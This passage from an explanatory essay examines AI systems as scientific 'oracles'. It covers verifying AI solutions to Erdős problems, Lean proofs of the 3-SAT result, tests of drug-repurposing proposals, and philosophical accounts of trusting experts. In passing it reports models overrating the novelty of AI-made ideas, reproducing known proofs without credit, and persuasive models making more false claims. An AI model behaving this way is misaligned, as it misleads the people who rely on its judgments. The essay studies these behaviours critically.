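C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

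Anyone can check this with a calculator, since C(100, 50) / C(98, 49) and (6 × 924) / (20 × 70) both equal 3.96. Someone noticed only later that a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad had asked essentially the same question, which a commenter on an online forum had called too easy.

In Problem 1089, from 1975, Erdős asked how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that he had asked it. Their answer is a nearly pure example of undiscovered public knowledge.

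The answer to Erdős problem 333 followed from a theorem that Erdős had published with a colleague in 1977, before he posed the question. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price learned this after Barreto posted a proof by GPT-5.2 on Christmas morning. Barreto believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself, but another user corrected him within hours. Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper and cited it in the last line of its answer.

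Earlier solutions are hard to find because their authors may have used different notation, proved something more general or never mentioned Erdős, so a failed search can't prove that none exists. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but only five were left when they posted the paper. Within days a reader, Wouter van Doorn, pointed out that the construction for problem 935 matched one he had posted under a different problem two months earlier, which left four. So nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. In five of these cases Aletheia cited the published answer, and in four it worked out a solution that someone had already found. Feng and colleagues think it quite plausible that people also found the four solutions still counted as new years ago, but didn't consider them worth publishing.

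### Subconscious plagiarism

When Aletheia produced a known solution without citing it, it might have worked out the solution independently or reproduced it from its training text. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism".

The researchers searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had looked up the earlier solutions. But the logs don't show whether the model had learned those solutions in training. The researchers could rule this out for problem 935, because van Doorn posted his comment after the training data's cut-off date. They thought it very likely for problem 1089, because Aletheia repeatedly mentioned in its reasoning a sequel to the 1981 paper with nearly identical bibliographic details.

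In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom follow Tao in treating novelty as a matter of degree. At one end, a model repeats a solution it has seen. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Someone looking for a missing connection wants that kind of recombination. Even if they don't mind whether the answer is new, attribution still matters because a published source gives them something to check the answer against, and other specialists may already have found the source's mistakes.

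Unpublished work is harder still to trace. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. Searching the literature can't settle either issue. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI has since promised better citations for published work.

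### Who can make each check

Correctness, relevance and novelty call for different knowledge, so one expert may not be able to judge all of them.

| Question | Who can answer it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | A specialist, or a computer if someone writes the proof in a formal language | Specialists' time, or the work of formalizing the proof |
| Is it on the question? | Whoever asked, or someone who knows the problem's history | Reading the original sources and settling definitions |
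| Is it new? | Specialists who have read widely, with help from search tools | Open-ended, because no search is complete |

Checking whether an answer addresses the question is easier for the person who asked it, because they know what they meant. Someone working on an inherited question may have to reconstruct what a dead mathematician had in mind. In either case it makes sense to do this check early, since it eliminated nearly four out of five correct answers in the sweep.

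People are tempted to leave the checking to the model. Price gives a chatbot's proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asks it to look for errors and repeats this until the proof seems sound. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the result, so he and Barreto find mathematicians who do. Others skip that step. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked, and that no human will ever read.

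Feng and colleagues add that anyone who says AI speeds up science should count the hours people spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. By that measure, the December sweep may well have taken more expert time than its 13 results justified. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the solutions they then thought new merited a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

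### What a machine-checked proof settles

A computer can do most of the work of checking correctness. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. Readers then don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is valuable when the writer is a model whose bad proofs look much like its good ones.

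The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "x or y or not z". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method is fundamentally faster, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

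Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains OpenAI's result. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), up to a constant, and this shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, the algorithm therefore eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, so the hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model made the same discovery, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied Lean proofs. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger one.

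The kernel checks the theorem as written in the file, but someone still has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, considers this the real issue, rather than bugs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean file, for example, proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The exponent divided by n still shrinks to zero, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

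Anthropic had other copies of its models compare the Lean proof with its paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). It also kept the file containing the statement short so that people could check it. Volunteers have since read both companies' formal statements and added checks connecting the idealized computer in the Lean proofs to the more ordinary one in the papers. Lean saves time mainly by letting people read a short statement instead of a long proof, even when nobody yet understands the proof.

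Lean can't determine whether a theorem answers the question someone cares about. If an engineer had asked an oracle for a faster way to solve scheduling problems, which people often translate into problems like 3-SAT, the refutation would be correct and new but useless to the engineer. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method used in practice.

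One precaution is to settle the formal statement before anyone attempts a proof. Epoch AI did this for the 68 hard problems in its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the statements came from an existing library. Software translated the rest into Lean, and Bloom reviewed those translations. A model has to prove or disprove the exact statement, and a separate program rejects any submission that changes it or adds assumptions. This stops a model from substituting an easier problem, but the statement itself may be easier than the problem someone meant to pose. For example, a faithful translation of problem 75 as Erdős misstated it in 1995 would have passed all of these checks.

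Formalizing a proof can also be a huge task. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny share of published mathematics exists in Lean. A system restricted to that share has fewer findings to connect, which is a particular problem when the aim is to connect distant fields.

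### From obscure problems to hard ones

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have answered any of them. This conclusion covers only the 13 problems from one sweep and doesn't explain why the other 687 were open. The method also made this conclusion likely, because a model from December 2025 was bound to do best on easy problems that few people had tried.

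Models have since solved far harder problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced the solution to the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made about the answer in 1946. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The Navier–Stokes solution, which Quanta Magazine attributes to a group of 10,000 AI agents, settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

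Most such announcements leave out the failures. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each of ten results in August 2026, but not the number of problems on which it had spent the money in vain. A few efforts do allow a rate to be calculated:

| Attempt | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 listed as open | 13 resolved, 4 apparently for the first time |
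| Google DeepMind, announced May 2026 | 353 already stated in formal logic | 9 solved |
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 chosen for difficulty and interest | 2 solved |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Results on 372 |

The lists differ too much in difficulty for these rates to show a trend. Bloom chose Epoch AI's 68 problems so that a solution to any one would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra had $300 and 72 hours for each problem. Four other models solved none under the same limits. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Successful attempts cost $47 to $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68.

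Many of those come from OpenAI's October release, which contained 722 papers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

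Some of the harder results also look like missing connections. The solution to the famous unit distance problem used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", which implies that the tools were already in print.

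Separate specialties may be only part of the reason people missed it. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggests that believing Erdős's conjecture was true probably limited their progress, since it would have discouraged them from looking for a counterexample. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks of having the model's proof. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

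## Choosing which proposals to test, and what tests have shown

Outside mathematics, checking an answer usually means running an experiment, which takes equipment and time, so laboratories test ideas far more slowly than an oracle can produce them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes testing as the new bottleneck in science. Anyone with a long list of proposals therefore has to decide which few to test.

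### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an oracle proposes 100,000 links between drugs and diseases, and 1 in 1,000 is real, meaning the drug helps patients. A filter then keeps 90 percent of the real links and rejects 95 percent of the false ones.

| | Real links | False links | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1 percent |
| After the filter | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8 percent |

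Most proposals that pass the filter are still false because real links are so rare, as with the 50 million pairs of medical concepts. But a laboratory that tests the surviving proposals in random order will find a real link about once in 57 tests, instead of once in 1,000 without the filter.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of real links kept / share of false links kept)

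In this example, that is 1/999 × 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 999. When real links are rare, a filter helps mainly by rejecting false ones. If this filter kept every real link, the share of real links in the list would rise only to 2.0 percent. If it let through 0.5 percent of the false links instead of 5 percent, the share would rise to 15 percent.

A second filter of the same quality would leave 81 real links and about 250 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the list would be real. This assumes the two filters make independent mistakes. If the second filter is the same model reading the same proposals again, it will probably pass many of the false links it passed before. In the worst case, the second pass removes nothing, and the share of real links stays at 1.8 percent.

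### Models that seldom reject an idea

A good filter would therefore reject nearly everything, but Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found that current models seldom reject anything. They took 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and invited the scientists who wrote them to judge hypotheses about their own research. For each preprint, a model extracted the puzzle it addressed, the background facts and its hypotheses. Bao and colleagues gave the puzzle and background, but not the hypotheses, to 26 models and asked each to propose its own. Each scientist then rated five of these proposals from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

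Bao and colleagues also counted how often the models proposed a null hypothesis, which states that an expected effect or link is absent. An example for Raynaud's disease is that fish oil does not reduce attacks. The human authors proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Neither giving the models more of the paper nor letting them search the web closed the gap. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the human authors had preliminary results and years of experience to draw on. Part of the gap may also arise because models learn from journals, which publish few null results.

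The models were also poor judges. Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, choosing the tenth of proposals that a model with a correlation of 0.35 rates highest would raise the average expert rating by only about 0.6 standard deviations over a random draw. Choosing by the expert ratings themselves would raise it by about 1.75.

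The scientists gave weak ideas very low ratings, while the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Models did somewhat better when they had to choose between two hypotheses, agreeing with the scientist 53 to 61 percent of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way. This is a worry for any system that has a model rank ideas by comparing them in pairs, as Google's Co-Scientist does. But Bao and colleagues tested general models in a single round, while Co-Scientist reviews the literature and debates its leading hypotheses before choosing.

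Model judges also favored ideas from models. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the experts' ratings. A model asked whether its own idea is new will therefore probably overrate its novelty, so a literature search is a better check.

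Expert ratings can also be wrong. Nobody tested these hypotheses experimentally for the survey, so the low correlations show that models disagree with scientists, not that the scientists are right. The scientists also had biases. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their published work, and an idea's probability affected their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses no lower than other scientists did. All respondents knew that the ideas came from AI, so the source may explain some of this reluctance.

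Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would call more novel 69 percent of the time. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time. The trained model would be a better filter than an ordinary model for someone who wants to know what experts think, but a worse one for someone looking for a connection that experts have overlooked, because it has learned their preference for familiar ideas.

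Asking an oracle to "find a link between this disease and an existing drug" presupposes that a link exists. The survey did not measure how often models answer "no" when asked whether a particular link is real, but models that so rarely propose the absence of an effect seem unlikely to say, unprompted, that there is no link. It would make sense to ask separately for the best argument that the link is absent, and to give that argument to whoever chooses the experiments.

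People can also measure a filter's false positive rate by adding unlabeled proposals that have already failed in the laboratory. If the filter passes 40 of 100 such proposals, its list in the invented example would contain about 40,000 false links, and only 0.2 percent of the list would be real. The failed proposals should be unpublished, since a model may recognize published failures without being able to spot new ones. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of unpublished failures among Co-Scientist's limitations.

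### Leukemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues reported laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's proposals in February 2025, and *Nature* published a paper on the system in May 2026. In one project, they had the system consider 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, which make 75,900 pairs. They kept the pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5 in the system's review and at least 0.99 out of 1 in a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on. They used the database score only to remove obvious mistakes.

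An oncologist then removed proposals that made no clinical sense. Pamidronate, for example, looked promising because cancer patients who took it had better outcomes in observational studies, but it had helped them mainly by preventing fractures and other complications of cancer in the bones, not by slowing the cancer. Six oncologists later gave 78 of the system's proposals high ratings for rigor, originality and feasibility, but a clinician had already removed the unpromising ones, so the ratings reflect the clinician's selection as well as the system's output.

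For acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, experts picked five drugs from 30 top-ranked candidates, allowing drugs that already had some supporting evidence. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of leukemia cells in a dish, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, halved viability at a concentration as low as 7 nanomolar.

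The researchers next asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukemia, even in a laboratory. Experts chose three from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, worked against leukemia cells. It halved the viability of one cell line at 13 nanomolar, but took 517 and 817 nanomolar to do the same in the other two. The discovery was also a small step, because according to Co-Scientist's output, researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukemia, and the idea was moderately novel. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound and not an approved drug, so it lacks the record of safe use in patients that makes repurposing attractive.

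Three successes in five and one in three are respectable results, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison, because many cancer drugs will harm leukemia cells in a dish at some concentration. If oncologists working without the system would have picked drugs that succeed just as often, the system has saved them some reading but has not improved their choices. Eight drugs are also too few to show whether the system does worse when there is no earlier evidence to guide it.

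### Liver fibrosis

The liver experiment did include a comparison with a human expert. Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to liver failure, and it has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence, might contribute to the scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the paper, chose two other targets after reviewing the literature.

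The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, small clusters of cells that reproduce some of an organ's structure. They grew the organoids from human stem cells and added TGF-beta, a signaling protein that causes scarring.

| Target | Who chose it | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|
| Histone deacetylases (HDACs) | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
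| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | All three drugs blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | The drug did not reduce fibrosis and was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | The drug did not reduce fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | The drug did not reduce fibrosis |

The drugs that worked also increased the amount of healthy liver tissue in the organoids. The result is encouraging for Co-Scientist, but two successes in three against none in two is weak evidence. If two of the five targets work, someone picking three at random would pick both good ones 3 times in 10. Peltz was also only one expert, and he told Co-Scientist to focus on epigenomic effects, so the system did not find this area of research by itself.

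Dolan (2025) reports in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in a medical database, of which seven mentioned vorinostat and only two had directly tested it for fibrosis. Peltz's own targets had more published support. So in this small test, the amount of published support was a poor guide to which drugs would work, and the system helped mainly by drawing attention to a published idea that most specialists had passed over.

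Guan and colleagues added the drugs at the same time as the TGF-beta, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but patients usually already have scars when they see a doctor. Peltz told Dolan that his laboratory was studying whether vorinostat can reduce established fibrosis.

### A bacterial puzzle whose answer was known

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns the spread of genes between bacteria. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, are stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They move between bacteria with the help of phages. A typical phage holds its DNA in a shell called a capsid and has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA. Most phages infect only one species or a few strains, so microbiologists were puzzled to find identical cf-PICIs in several species.

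José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found the explanation but not yet published it. The cf-PICIs make their own capsids, which leave the cell without tails. Outside, they attach to tails from many different phages, which let them enter different species. Levey, in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, reports that the team chose a question it had already answered because a new answer might have taken years to check. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts.

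People then disputed how much of the answer the team had supplied. Gottweis and colleagues gave the system a page of background and two papers, one of which was the team's own description of cf-PICIs. In that paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023) had shown that these elements carry genes for a capsid but none for a tail. Under an electron microscope, they saw the elements' small capsids attached to phage tails. When they disabled the genes for making and filling the capsid, the element almost always stopped spreading.

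The title of a paper the system had been reading already stated that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, so the system did not have to discover this. But in that paper's experiments, the phage that supplied the tails was growing in the same bacterium as the cf-PICI. The system still had to suggest that the capsids could also use tails from phages that infect other species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything was already published, "but in different bits".

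Critics were right that the idea was not wholly new, but that is to be expected when the discovery is a connection between existing findings. Fish oil's effects on the blood, for example, were already in print when Swanson connected them to Raynaud's. A better reason for caution is that the team knew the answer when it chose which papers to provide, so it had done part of the search itself, even though Co-Scientist could also search the open literature. Any specialist would naturally supply such a paper, so the test was realistic for a specialist's assistant, but less so for a tool used by someone who doesn't know where to look.

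The step does not seem to have been trivial for models of the time. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) put the question to other language models, and Dolan reports that none produced the correct hypothesis. But this was one question that the researchers had picked themselves, so it can't show how often the system's first choice is right.

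Google DeepMind contrasts the system's two days with most of a decade of work by Penadés's team and writes that the insight would have saved years. Knowing which hypothesis to test first might well have spared the team some dead ends. But the system started from a 2023 paper that came out of those years of work and was not available in 2015. The system also did none of the experiments, and without the laboratory's unpublished results, nobody reading its five hypotheses could have known that the first was correct.

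### Robin's candidate for macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results and uses them to propose further experiments. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris (phagocytosis). Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two drug candidates from this work, ripasudil and KL001. Ripasudil is already in clinical use, and laboratory tests on cells confirmed its effect.

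Robin then proposed measuring which genes became more active in treated cells. Its analysis pointed to ABCA1 as a possible part of the mechanism and a possible target for other drugs. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) calls Robin the first biological discovery system to join these steps in one continuous workflow, although people still did the laboratory work.

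*Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) also reports that the developers validated the work in primary human cells. These cells come directly from human tissue, so they usually resemble cells in the body more closely than a line that laboratories have grown for years. That makes the result more convincing, but it is not an independent replication by a laboratory with no stake in Robin. In May 2026, *Nature*'s press release on Robin and Co-Scientist stated that Robin's suggested treatments still needed preclinical tests and clinical trials. Clearing debris better in a dish also doesn't show that a treatment would preserve someone's sight, since the disease develops over years.

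### Kosmos's accuracy by type of statement

Counting successful drugs doesn't measure the accuracy of a system's other statements. Mitchener and colleagues measured this for Kosmos, Edison Scientific's system for analyzing a dataset alongside the literature. They took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to classify each as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to reproduce each analysis or find their own support in the literature. They judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate.

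The results differed by type of statement. The counts and intervals below follow from the published percentages and the total of 102.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Percentage | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 | 74 to 92 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 | 64 to 92 |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9 | 36 to 77 |

Synthesis statements combine the data with the literature and interpret them, so they are the most likely to contain a missing connection. They were also the least reliable. There were only 19, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent, and statements from the same report may share mistakes, which would widen the range. The scientists accepted 70 of the other 83 statements, or 84 percent, so synthesis statements are probably less accurate, though the size of the gap is unclear.

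The risk of error grows when a conclusion depends on several statements. If a conclusion needs one statement of each type, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41 percent. Checking the citations will catch some bad conclusions, but it can't catch those where Kosmos combined two accurate findings and drew the wrong inference from them.

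For example, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and it correctly identified the main change, which was in how the brain handles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 substances matched those in the original analysis. Kosmos then concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides rather than making new ones, because it found no strong correlation between the products and the raw materials for making them. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

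Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, tested this kind of inference on problems with known answers. They took mechanisms from papers in 14 scientific fields and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in real datasets. AI agents then analyzed part of the data and wrote explanations in their own words. To score each explanation, a separate model used it to predict whether a quantity would rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agents had not seen. The agents' explanations fell well short of the true mechanisms. This suggests that, when choosing experiments, it is useful to prefer a proposal that predicts something competing proposals do not, because an experiment can then count against it.

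### Cells, organoids, animals and patients

All the drug results described above for Co-Scientist and Robin come from cells or organoids. These tests are quick enough to screen many proposals, but they don't show whether a drug would help a patient.

| Test | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a dish | The drug affects this kind of cell at a certain concentration | Whether enough of it reaches those cells in the body, and what it does elsewhere |
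| Organoids | The drug affects several human cell types growing together | The effects of circulation, other organs and years of disease |
| Animals | The drug works in a whole body at a tolerable dose | Whether the animal's disease is enough like the human one |
| Randomized trial in patients | Patients do better on average with the drug than without it | Often, why it works, and whether it causes rare or late harms |

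Tests on isolated cells can miss the harm a drug does elsewhere in the body. Cerivastatin reduced the viability of leukemia cells, but its manufacturer had withdrawn it from sale in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle breakdown in some patients. An effective drug can also fail these tests. Leflunomide was one of the two novel leukemia candidates that did not work. The body converts it into its active form, and isolated cells may do this poorly, so the failure is weaker evidence against the drug than it seems.

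Different tests can also disagree. Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs blocking it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, but the drug he tested had no effect in human organoids. Mice may scar by a different mechanism, in which case the organoids are the better guide, or the organoids may lack something the drug needs to work. Only a trial in patients could settle which result is right, and Guan and colleagues note that many promising fibrosis drugs have failed at that stage because they were unsafe or did not work.

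Because each test is so much more expensive than the one before, it makes sense to run the cheapest first. Suppose the 5,085 proposals left in the invented example all go through a test on cells that passes 80 percent of the real links and 10 percent of the false ones. That would leave 72 real links and about 500 false ones. An animal test with the same error rates would leave about 58 real and 50 false, so slightly more than half of the drugs that reached patients would help them. But testing them all would still take 108 clinical trials, and Every Cure's new funding will pay for 10. The filter and the two tests would also have discarded 42 of the original 100 real links.

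These figures again assume independent errors, which is optimistic. A drug that looks effective in cells only because the concentration is higher than a patient could tolerate may look effective in organoids for the same reason. After a drug succeeds in cells, a laboratory would therefore often learn more by checking whether a safe dose produces the tested concentration in the blood than by repeating the test in a second cell line.

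## Deciding what to believe when an answer cannot be checked

Some answers can't be tested in a laboratory. Suppose a government with high debt and rising prices asks an oracle what to do over the next ten years, and the oracle returns a 300-page plan covering taxes, pensions, interest rates and trade. Nobody can prove whether the plan would work, and the government can't test it on another country first. Even afterwards the evidence would be poor, because nobody would see how the economy would have done under a different plan. The finance minister has to decide whether to believe the oracle before the government tries the plan.

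People face a version of this problem whenever they rely on a doctor or an engineer who knows more than they do. Philosophers have studied what justifies this reliance.

### Epistemic dependence

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that someone can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it. A patient who accepts a diagnosis usually can't interpret the scan, but has good reasons to believe that the doctor can. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's evidence is about A and adds nothing to the case for p. A chain of people trusting one another must therefore end with someone who has evidence for p.

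Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that if such teams produce knowledge, then either a person can know something "vicariously" or the group knows something that no single member does.

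He concludes that a layperson should usually defer to experts, even when an objection the experts have dismissed still seems good to the layperson. The exceptions are when the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Suspicions like these matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

Deferring to an oracle is harder to justify than deferring to a human expert. Hardwig calls people experts because they have carried out a sustained inquiry, and a patient knows roughly what inquiry lies behind a medical opinion. The minister knows that the oracle learned to predict text and that its developers then rewarded some answers over others. That training may have produced something as good as an inquiry, but the minister needs a reason to think so, and a separate reason to think that the oracle reports what it found.

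Missing connections are easier to evaluate than answers such as economic plans. The fish oil hypothesis rested on published experiments that anyone could look up. An economic plan may also cite published findings, but the oracle may be the only source for the judgment that the plan's parts will work together.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig called the layperson's trust in experts blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replied that a novice can often find evidence about which of two experts to believe, and listed five kinds. The table applies each kind to an oracle.

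| Evidence | Use with human experts | Use with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A novice can see who answers whose objections | Weak, unless the reader can check the premises |
| Agreement from other experts | Counts if they are at least partly independent | Weak, because models share many errors |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Show that qualified people have tested this person | Useful for the abilities tested |
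| Interests and biases | Can justify distrust | Useful, though training can create biases that nobody has noticed |
| Track record | Probably the best evidence | The best evidence, for questions like those already checked |

A novice who can't follow an argument may still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. The minister can learn almost nothing about an oracle from such replies, because language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

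Credentials help us decide which people to believe partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who passes the examinations for a central bank's research department has usually also learned when a standard economic model doesn't apply. A language model could pass the same examinations without having learned this, so its scores are evidence of a narrower range of abilities.

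Money can bias experts without making them lie. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies did. An oracle's developer may have investors and customers to please, even though the oracle itself has no financial stake. The minister can ask who trained the oracle and what behavior they rewarded. The answer may give the minister a reason to distrust the oracle, but finding no such reason is only weak grounds for trusting it.

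Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given can still use the expert's track record, because some claims become easy to judge later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people alive today could work out whether it is correct, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees many such predictions come true can infer that the forecaster has some special knowledge, without acquiring that knowledge. Luck is an unlikely explanation when each question had thousands of possible answers.

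An oracle can build such a record much faster than a person because it can answer thousands of questions in a day. This kind of evidence therefore holds up best, but the minister wants to rely on it for a question unlike any in the record.

### Agreement among models

The minister might put the same question to several models and accept the majority answer. Suppose five sources each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

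10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five sources are each right 70 percent of the time and share all their errors, they always give the same answer, so the majority is also right 70 percent of the time.

The difference is larger when all five agree. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the sources were independent, the odds that they are right would be (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If they shared all their errors, the odds would still be 7 to 3.

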